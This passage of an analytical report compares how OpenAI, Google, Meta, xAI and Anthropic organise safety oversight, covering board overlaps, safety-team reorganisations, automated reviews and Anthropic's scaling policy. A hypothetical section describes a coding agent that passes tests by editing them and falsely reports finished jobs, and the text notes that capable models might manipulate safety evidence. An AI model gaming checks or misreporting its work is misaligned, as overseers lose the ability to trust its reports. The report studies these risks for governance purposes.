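| Robin Vince | Yes | No | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | Observer only | Yes, as chair | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Observer only | Yes | Joined after the list; worked at OpenAI until 2021 |

Three of the SSC's five members are also directors of OpenAI Group. As directors they may weigh profit against public benefit, but on the committee they must ignore profit. *Not For Private Gain* expressed doubt in 2025 that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could make this switch consistently. An annual training session seems a weak remedy.

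The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, because most of the people who would vote on a dismissal are also OpenAI Group directors. Shareholders can dismiss directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A committee member who keeps holding up profitable releases could therefore lose a seat on OpenAI Group's board, except for Kolter and Christiano, who don't sit on it.

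The SSC's members still face some financial pressure, because the Foundation's ability to make grants depends heavily on the value of its OpenAI shares. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The mission-only rule forbids members to act on such a motive, but a director may not notice its influence.

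Shared directors are useful because they hear about products, finances and delays as these happen, and a wholly separate Foundation board would rely even more on briefings. But that is a reason to have a few shared directors, hardly nine out of eleven. Kolter's observer rights also let him attend the company's meetings without taking on a director's duties to its shareholders. Giving foundation-only directors a majority on the SSC would remove much of the conflict without changing the rest of either board.

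OpenAI could have reduced the overlap when it recruited Vélez and Vince in July 2026, but it appointed each of them to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. According to Route Fifty, OpenAI did not respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked in 2025 how the company would protect the Foundation's independence.

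### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that, as an adviser there, he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. According to the same announcement, he is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards.

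In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he wanted outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

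Taylor welcomed Christiano's technical judgement, and the Foundation argued in its announcement that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment is OpenAI's best answer so far to its critics. Christiano knows how these models are trained and has good reason to ask about dangers that executives have left off the agenda. But he is one more part-time member, and OpenAI announced no staff to support him.

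Kolter's seat is also less secure than the committee's powers. The California agreement requires the Foundation to give notice before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but it doesn't require notice for replacing members. It names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but doesn't guarantee him a term. A board that wanted a more compliant committee could try to replace its members without changing its formal powers.

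Christiano's appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, gave the Foundation a second director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. That meets Delaware's requirement of two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and the word "current" is ambiguous. If it means someone who was a director when OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the directors from that time should have given up a seat at OpenAI Group. If it means anyone in office at the deadline, his appointment is enough. Not For Private Gain's summary of California's rule omits "current", which suggests that even these critics would accept a newcomer. OpenAI does not appear to have announced another foundation-only director since.

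## A safety team outside the model-building organisation: Google

Between 2021 and 2026, Google reorganised its AI ethics and safety teams at least five times, changing whom its reviewers work for. Some moves brought the teams closer to the people who build its models, while others took them further away. The teams' names are easy to confuse, so the table lists the moves in order.

| When | Team | Where Google put it |
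|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Several responsible AI teams | Under one executive, Marian Croak |
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | The Office of Compliance and Integrity |
| Early 2024 | Responsible Innovation | About 90% of staff to Trust and Safety, in global affairs; the rest stayed |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | AI responsibility, about 90 people | Global affairs |

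The 2021 change mainly put the teams under one boss. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described it as an attempt to stabilise groups working on ethics. The later moves put reviewers into divisions with quite different jobs.

### Reviewers in the compliance office

In 2018 Google published AI Principles for its projects. The Responsible Innovation team ran the daily work of applying them and made the first assessment of new projects, according to the technology news site 9to5Google. Its members included social scientists, ethicists and human rights specialists. Croak's Responsible AI group was separate, but she and Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, presented the company's work for 2022 together in *Responsible AI* (2023).

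In 2022 Google expanded Gennai's team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which covers the whole company. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the reason as "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". That is sensible, because a reviewer who works for one product division has little standing in another. Almost everything public about the move comes from Google, so it is hard to know what the staff thought of it.

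A case in the same update gives some idea of the reviewers' influence. Google had built two image generators, Parti and Imagen. Reviewers saw that a model that was allowed to generate people could produce deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, and Google blocked images of people even in internal tests. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could generate people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that existing face-detection software also worked on them. Google narrowed the ban to photorealistic faces.

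Here the reviewers noticed the danger, and researchers who knew the models found a way to restrict the models less. The narrower ban did not address stereotypes, which was part of the reason Google held Imagen back from public release. Google did not disclose who ordered the original ban, or whether the reviewers could have kept it in place against the researchers' wishes. In another case in the update, researchers at Google Translate applied for a review of a new dataset, and the reviewers recommended that they publish a description of how they had made it. Such recommendations are useful, but they do not give reviewers the authority to decide.

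A central team also can't follow every project. Google partly addressed this with a network of trained volunteers, which grew from 75 people to 423 in about a year. They spent up to a fifth of their working hours advising on the AI Principles and helping look for harms in products. They needed their managers' approval to take part, so a manager with a deadline could keep them at their usual work.

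### Two opposite moves in 2024

The arrangement in the compliance office lasted little more than a year. *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024) reports that in early 2024 Google moved about 90% of the Responsible Innovation team to Trust and Safety and kept the rest where it was. Gennai, who had founded the team, left suddenly. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* places Trust and Safety within global affairs, and reports that employees doubted whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had just put responsible AI at the top of the company's priorities for the year.

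In a note to staff that April, published as *Building for our AI future*, Pichai wrote that Google had recently moved some responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing AI. He didn't name Responsible Innovation, but the timing suggests it was one of them.

The reviewers may have gained money and testers from the move, but they lost their founder, and most of them went from a team with one job to a department with many. Google has not published what happened to their powers. Even if those powers did not formally change, a team that loses its leader and nine-tenths of its people will probably find it harder to persuade a product division.

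Pichai also announced in the note that the Responsible AI teams would move in the other direction, from Google Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and ...". He expected the two changes to clarify who was accountable for what and to improve the feedback between models, products and users.

Google moved the Responsible AI teams from Research to DeepMind while it was moving all its model-building teams there. If the Responsible AI teams had stayed in Research, they would have ended up further from the models than before, so the transfer protected their access to the models at least as much as it improved it. It also made them part of the organisation whose models they studied, under leaders who had to deliver those models.

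No staff objection to this transfer seems to have become public. In the same note, Pichai warned employees that Google was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He also wanted to preserve open discussion and didn't mention safety reviewers, but it was an awkward time to complain about a reorganisation.

After these moves, Google had responsibility staff both in model development and elsewhere in the company. Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, and Helen King, DeepMind's head of responsibility, wrote the foreword to Google's 2026 progress report together, according to AI Magazine (2026). This arrangement can work well if staff close to the models tell those close to the products what to look for. Within months, Google moved much of DeepMind's responsibility staff out of DeepMind.

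### Ninety people leave DeepMind

The 2026 transfer followed a change in DeepMind's leadership. On August 5 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would stop running the lab and become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge of frontier research and Gemini, Google's main family of models, reporting directly to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai told staff that Google had to "continue to move fast".

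Google was behind its rivals at the time. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines. DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritise coding. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported that other insiders complained of bureaucracy, scarce computing power and disputes between project leaders. Their complaints about bureaucracy might have included safety review, but none of the reported complaints singled it out.

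At a meeting on August 6, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several "nontechnical" teams would move from DeepMind to corporate Google, according to two of Cai's sources. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the AI responsibility team, of about 90 people, would join global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September. "Nontechnical" is an odd description of the AI responsibility team, if Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu meant to include it.

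The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including how chatbots affect them psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Journal's report, describes two main worries among the staff. The staff thought the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right questions and detect threats.

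Staff took these objections to their managers, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter item on the Journal's story. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google may have had an ordinary reason, since a team can't move as a unit if its members can opt out. But the refusals show how little say reviewers had over whom they reported to, even when they believed the change would make their work worse.

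Google denied that the move would harm its safety work. It told the Journal that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". That summer, OpenAI did the opposite and merged safety with research.

### What the testers may no longer see

Google's reply is more convincing for the team's research on users than for the other half of its work. Evidence that a chatbot makes some users dependent or distressed comes largely from how people use the finished product. Trust and Safety was part of global affairs when it absorbed the Responsible Innovation staff in 2024. If it is still there, researchers who study users may now be closer to colleagues who handle complaints and abuse.

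Tests for biological or chemical danger depend more on information from the developers. If Gemini's developers added a large set of laboratory protocols to the training data to make the model more useful to scientists, a tester in the same organisation might hear about it over lunch and start writing questions about laboratory work before training ended. A tester in another division might learn of it only from a document at the end of training, or might never learn of it and run last year's questions. In that last case, the model would get a reassuring score on a test that no longer covered its main danger.

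Formal access could prevent much of this. Google could give the team early versions of each model, a version that rarely refuses requests, and notice of major changes in training. The staff feared losing access, but Google has not published what access they kept, so it may already do this. Informal access is harder to replace, because someone who doesn't know that the developers have changed the training data has no reason to ask for the details.

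By early December 2026, no one had published an account of how the transfer had worked. Google's statement and the staff's objections were both made before it took effect, so they are predictions. The staff's detailed knowledge of the work makes their objections more credible, but people often dislike a reorganisation and some then find that it changes little. Outsiders would also find it hard to trace a missed danger to the move.

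### Distance from developers is not independence

The 2026 transfer made the team's management more separate from the developers', and on paper its work now counts as separate review. But the staff expected to become less independent, meaning less protected from punishment for findings that were unwelcome to people with a stake in them.

The safety team's new division, global affairs, has its own stake in what the team finds. Testers might discover that a new Gemini model can give a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen in the same month that Google's lobbyists are telling lawmakers that voluntary safeguards are enough. Without falsifying anything, a manager in global affairs could ask for softer wording, order another round of checks before the result goes to anyone else, or give next year's budget to a less awkward line of research. There is no public evidence that this has happened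 at Google, but the managers who now set the team's work and pay have a reason to want it.

The team faced a different pressure under DeepMind's leaders, who had a late model to deliver and knew a bad test result could delay it further. Global affairs doesn't have to ship Gemini, so its managers have less reason to resent a delay. They also have to deal with governments after an accident, so they have a reason to want early warning of one. The new reporting line could therefore be better for decisions about when to release a model, but it looks worse for research that Google might have to publish or show to a regulator.

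A policy division may also be worse at judging the work. A manager who can't tell a strong biology test from a weak one can't easily reward the strong one, and may favour work that is easy to present in a meeting. Staff who wanted to stay among researchers may have worried about this as much as about censorship.

The lab did not offer complete protection either. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. DeepMind engineers doubted this and thought Google was gradually absorbing the lab. Either way, a team that has left DeepMind can no longer rely on the lab's autonomy for protection.

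Both reporting lines also end with Pichai. Kavukcuoglu reports to him, and everyone in global affairs ultimately does too. If the testers and the Gemini team disagree about a model and their managers can't settle it, Pichai can decide, and he has told staff that Google must accelerate. Moving a team from one of his divisions to another doesn't change that. Caputo's proposed protections for safety teams, such as limits on dismissal, would do more for the team's independence, and Google could grant them without moving anyone.

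Reviewers also depend on the rules they apply, and a new reporting line doesn't protect those either. The AI Principles that Responsible Innovation used in 2022 ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed that commitment in February 2025, as Nolan recounts, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. A reviewer who objected to the deal could no longer cite the commitment, whichever division they worked in.

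## Safety staff inside research and product teams

OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive while Google was preparing to move its responsibility staff out of DeepMind in the summer of 2026. When safety specialists work inside a development team, the same manager is responsible for both the launch date and the safeguards.

### A specialist on a model team

At a hypothetical company, a team of 40 engineers and one safety specialist is training a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. All of them report to the head of the team.

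A safety specialist can do the most good before training starts, when the team decides what to reward. For example, an engineer proposes giving the model points whenever its code passes a set of tests. The specialist has seen models pass by editing the tests, so they agree to put the test files out of the model's reach and to add some impossible tasks, on which the model earns points only by admitting that it failed. These changes take an afternoon, whereas fixing the fault after training could mean repeating weeks of expensive work.

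During training, the specialist tests the model every week and keeps the results. In week five, the model starts reporting that it has finished jobs when it hasn't. A tester in another department might see only that the final model does this. The specialist knows when it began, asks what changed that week, and learns that an engineer had added tasks with an automatic grader that was easy to fool. The team then removes those tasks.

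Next, the specialist and the engineers agree that the agent can launch only if it falsely reports success in fewer than one in 1,000 test jobs and always asks a person before deleting anything. Setting such limits early helps, because a team that waits until launch week already knows the model's score and will be tempted to pick a limit the model meets.

Eight days before launch, the rate is one in 200, and the engineers need three weeks to bring it down. The specialist wants to wait and the lead engineer doesn't, so they take it to the head of the team. The head can delay the launch, release a restricted version that can't delete files, or relax the limit. Delay has an obvious cost, because customers have signed contracts and the head's bonus depends on those contracts. Waiting may prevent an accident, but nobody would ever know that it had. A conscientious head might still decide to launch,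 and that could be the right decision.

When a safety specialist on a product team disagrees with the team's head about a launch, the dispute may go no further. The specialist could appeal to the head's boss, but the boss has promised the same launch date to someone else, and appealing means going over the person who writes the specialist's performance review. Under separate review, the disagreement would be between two departments, and an executive above both would probably hear about it. Within one team, a ten-minute conversation can settle it and leave no record. The company could fix much of this with little effort by writing down the launch conditions and letting only someone outside the team waive them.

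### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Researchers described similar pressures before AI companies began writing safety frameworks. The people they interviewed worked on what the industry calls responsible AI, which mostly concerns harms such as bias and invasion of privacy, so their experience is only a rough guide to work on catastrophic risk.

Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. The practitioners commonly described organisations that dealt with problems only after outside pressure, such as bad press. It was often unclear who was accountable for a harm, and people had little incentive to spend time preventing one.

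For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies that focused on product launches. Their employers used metrics to set goals and rewards, but ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues and knowledge they relied on. Staff who raised concerns therefore took on much of the risk personally, especially those from marginalised groups.

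People who agree to talk about this work may be more frustrated than their colleagues, and interviews can't establish how common a problem is. Reviewers in a separate department would also face some of these difficulties, since avoided harm is no easier to quantify there. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly. Reorganisation probably hurts embedded staff more than separate reviewers, because their influence comes from knowing the right engineers and seldom from formal power.

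### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, according to *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, an article on the technology news site TNW. Alignment researchers need chips for their experiments and usually compete for them with the teams that train and sell models. The pledge was supposed to spare Superalignment that competition, but Fortune later reported that the team never got the promised computing power. Neither outsiders nor, apparently, the team's leaders could enforce the pledge.

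Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But they no longer had leaders who worked only on Superalignment, or a share of computing power they could publicly claim.

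OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Its economists went to work for Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where OpenAI was moving the others, according to Fortune (2024). He wrote that he wanted more independence and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. He also told colleagues that he was helping to hand some projects to a new team, Mission Alignment.

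That team lasted about 16 months. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded it and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company that summer. TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission, which is quite different from running experiments on how to control a model.

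It is a little misleading to count these as three safety teams of the same kind, because one did technical research, another gave advice, and Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's mission. Nothing public suggests that any of them could stop a release, but each could raise long-term concerns under its own name and leader, and OpenAI lost that when it broke them up.

The preparedness team was closer to release decisions. OpenAI and the Financial Times dispute whether the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but their accounts partly agree. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson described separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro,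 whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

OpenAI added that the subject leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If so, they aren't embedded staff in the strict sense, because they report to a safety manager rather than the head of a product team. TNW is more worried that no single team now assesses all the risks together. For example, a model might be fairly good at both breaking into computers and AI research without reaching the Critical threshold in either. Together, those abilities might let it tamper with the training of its successor. A specialist in each subject could reasonably report no serious problem, so Jain or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would have to notice the combined risk.

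TNW also acknowledges that a single team has its own weakness, since warnings can pile up in a central office while the engineers who could act on them are busy elsewhere. Spreading safety work across teams may get a biology warning to the right engineer sooner, as long as someone still combines the findings before a launch.

### The July 2026 merger

Earlier in July, OpenAI had changed its structure so that all its safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who ran alignment and now became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change to staff in a memo that WIRED reporter Maxwell Zeff saw. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain took over his job on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI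 still had a separate head of preparedness at that point.

Chen argued for the merger by writing that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". As a result, he wrote, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to WIRED, he said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

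The argument is good but incomplete. Suppose a safety team needs four weeks to study and report on a finished model. If the company releases one model a year, the developers have plenty of time to use the report when they build the next. If it releases one every six weeks, they will have nearly finished the next model by the time they read the report. The safety team can rush, though shorter testing periods have their own drawbacks, or it can start work before training ends.

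But starting earlier doesn't require a shared boss, since a specialist can work beside the developers and report to a manager elsewhere. Chen's point about coordination provides part of the reason for having one. When safety staff and researchers want the same chips, or disagree about whether to repeat part of a training run, one executive can settle it in a morning, while two might spend a week on it and then have to ask the chief executive. If OpenAI has dozens of such disagreements for each model, a shared boss could save a lot of time and even help safety staff win some arguments they would otherwise lose by default.

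Critics, as summarised by TNW, say a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product than one that reports directly to the company's leadership. Faster releases make this worse because they bring more deadlines at which Glaese may have to choose between the research plan and a safeguard. If she chooses badly, the head of safety has to appeal to her own boss's boss. Managers also influence who keeps their job, which became an issue at OpenAI in October 2026, when the company dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

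The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, emphasises that Glaese in turn reports to Chen. But *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, on the minor site Intelligibberish, relays a report by The Information that safety was already under Chen by the spring of 2026. If the report is right, safety was already under research before the July merger, which added a manager between the head of safety and Chen. Altman's decision to hand safety to Chen may have mattered more than the merger, though it got less attention.

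Glaese's background as an alignment researcher also complicates the criticism. She may be better able than most executives to tell a serious warning from a weak one, and she can now ask researchers to change a training plan in response. OpenAI has not published a case in which she delayed a model against the researchers' wishes, or one in which she refused to.

The merger did not change the formal release procedure, so the shared boss matters most earlier, when staff choose which dangers to test for, how long to spend on them and which problems to escalate. A poor choice then could prevent later reviewers from learning about a problem they would have objected to.

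### Reading the departures

Many safety staff have left OpenAI, but not every departure was necessarily a criticism of the company. Some who left gave reasons. Leike wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Brundage cited the limits on publishing. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 were left by August 2024. He told Goldman that he thought people were "individually giving up", but he couldn't speak to the reasons behind every resignation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

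The departures of 2026 are harder to interpret. Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics lead Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, all left around the same time, as did the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, the company was rebuilding its leadership before an expected stock market listing. One source described the exits as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, though that source may have had reasons to put it that way. Because business executives left in the same period, a safety executive's exit alone is weak evidence of a dispute about safety. Zeff's report gives no reason for Heidecke's departure.

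The departures can do damage whatever their cause. A specialist who has watched three generations of models go wrong knows which reassuring test results not to trust, and a new hire needs time to learn that. Embedded staff also lose the engineers who used to tell them things informally. If Kokotajlo's count is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of that experience within months.

### Meta's questionnaire

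At OpenAI, specialists still assess the risks, whichever team they work in. Meta went further in 2025 by letting product teams and software handle many reviews without a specialist. These were mostly reviews of changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for issues such as privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or violent content. They were not used to decide whether a frontier model was safe to release, although Meta was considering automating some AI safety reviews too.

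Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, described the change for the US broadcaster NPR from internal documents. Under the old system, a team could not send an update to billions of users until human risk assessors had approved it. Under the new one:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system immediately identifies the risks and sets requirements for dealing with them.
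3. The product team checks that it has met the requirements, and launches.

People still review some projects, for example if the risks are new or the team wants more advice. But human review is no longer the default, and the team that built the product decides whether to ask for it.

The documents described a plan to automate "up to 90%" of risk assessments, so the widely quoted 90% figure was a planned maximum, not a measured result. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, also referred to 90% of cases when he told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". A current employee told NPR that the roll-out had been speeding up through April and May 2025.

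Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. The reply is consistent with the 90% figure if nine out of ten changes are routine, and many, such as a new colour for a button, probably are. But the documents listed youth risk, violent content and AI safety among the areas Meta was considering for automation, and these are hard to describe as low-risk in general.

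A lot depends on who notices that a change isn't routine. For example, a team might add a feature that shows users which friends are nearby. The engineers could truthfully answer that it collects no new data, because the app already had everyone's location. A reviewer who has dealt with stalking cases would see at once that a stalker could use it. The AI system might also identify the danger if the questionnaire included enough detail, but the engineers have no reason to mention a danger they haven't thought of. An audit might catch the mistake after the feature has reached users.

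Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. It judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen some self-assessments become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. He accepted that automation could make the reviews more efficient, but thought their quality would suffer if Meta automated too much. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation. She argued that a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI, with humans checking it.

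Automation could improve the difficult reviews if Meta let reviewers spend the time saved on them. If Meta instead cut the number of reviewers, there would be fewer people to notice a bad automated decision. The NPR report includes no figures on harm before and after the change, so the critics' prediction and Meta's reassurance remain untested.

Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep responsibility for decisions and oversight concerning products and user data in the European Union, according to an internal announcement. EU law places strict duties on large platforms, which may explain why Meta kept a different arrangement there. In the United States, a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to carry out privacy reviews, but the company evidently believed it could do so with far fewer human reviewers.

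### Musk's case against a safety department

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, has taken the idea of shared responsibility furthest. One of its co-founders, Jimmy Ba, led both research and safety until he announced his departure in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, Musk told staff that he was organising the company into four areas: Grok, coding, video, and a project to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

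The technology site The Verge noticed that the organisation chart Musk shared did not mention a safety team. Zvi Mowshowitz posted parts of The Verge's article online and recorded Musk's reply in his blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk said that xAI had no safety team "because everyone's job is safety", and that a safety department would be "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and the safest rocket.

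Musk's criticism of other companies is partly fair. An advisory group that executives can ignore gives outsiders some comfort and may let engineers assume that somebody else is dealing with the danger. But his remedy is to remove the department, when he could have given it power. He also didn't explain how xAI makes sure that employees do their safety work. If 50 engineers each assume that a colleague has tested the image generator for abuse, the test may not happen even if all of them care about safety.

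Musk's examples don't support his argument much either. Mowshowitz pointed out that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. He also disputed that Teslas are the safest cars. Musk mentioned that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule to carry astronauts, but NASA does its own examination of the capsule before putting anyone on board.

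Former employees gave The Verge a much bleaker account of xAI. One said that the company had let its safety team go and that "safety is a dead org at xAI". That person knew of little or no review of the models beyond basic filters, such as those against child sexual abuse material. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", that engineers put changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed those changes. That person believed that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship and wanted the model to be "more unhinged".

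Both spoke anonymously after leaving, and they may have had grievances. Their accounts also differ slightly, since one described basic filters and the other "zero safety". Musk explained some of the departures as part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. However, when he answered Mowshowitz, he defended the lack of a safety team and did not describe any other review. Musk and his critics agree that xAI had no dedicated safety team in February 2026.

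A lawsuit may produce better evidence of how shared responsibility worked at xAI. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to prioritise safety as it developed Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If his claims are true, xAI fired him for taking responsibility for safety, which Musk later said was everyone's responsibility.

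## One safety policy for the whole company: Anthropic

Anthropic also treats safety as everyone's job, but unlike xAI, it has written down what that involves and made someone responsible for checking. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a shared-principle model with checks by a Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and sometimes outside reviewers.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

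### From draft to decision

For each danger in a Risk Report, Anthropic's experts describe how the harm could happen, what the tests found, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains. They also have to explain why the benefits justify that risk.

Colleagues then criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. Its August 2026 report included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may find gaps that people missed, but it is odd to have a model judge whether similar models are safe. The policy recognises that capable models might manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment.

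After the chief executive and the officer decide, they must send the report and the internal comments to the board and the Trust. Under this rule, which OpenAI's framework lacks, an executive who overrules an objection can't keep it from the directors.

By then, though, the decision is usually final, because the board and the Trust have to approve only reports in which the risks from rivals' models play a "major role". For example, Anthropic might conclude that its model could help a terrorist, but that a rival's model could provide the same help. Any company can make that argument, so requiring more approvals makes sense. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, and it leaves questions of interpretation to the officer.

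A launch doesn't have to wait for a Risk Report. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions between reports. In the next report, Anthropic must review internal deployments that no report had covered and consider whether they still seem reasonable. This review may improve later decisions, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the earlier ones.

### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

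Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it is past the company's threshold for automating AI research. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that a public version leaves out this much.

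Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They may publish criticism of Anthropic's report and its conduct, provided they protect confidential information.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, so they normally start after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic wants reviews to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require this. About once a year, another outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

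### Reporting a breach

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic finds that a monitoring system described in the latest Risk Report has been off for two weeks. She can point to the report, because the company has promised either to keep its practices in line with it or to track and report noteworthy changes. Without written rules, she could only argue that leaving the system off was unwise.

She can report the problem anonymously or under her own name. If she isn't sure it breaks the policy, she can ask informally, through a route that Anthropic (2026) announced in March. She can choose who receives her report, including the officer and an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If her complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

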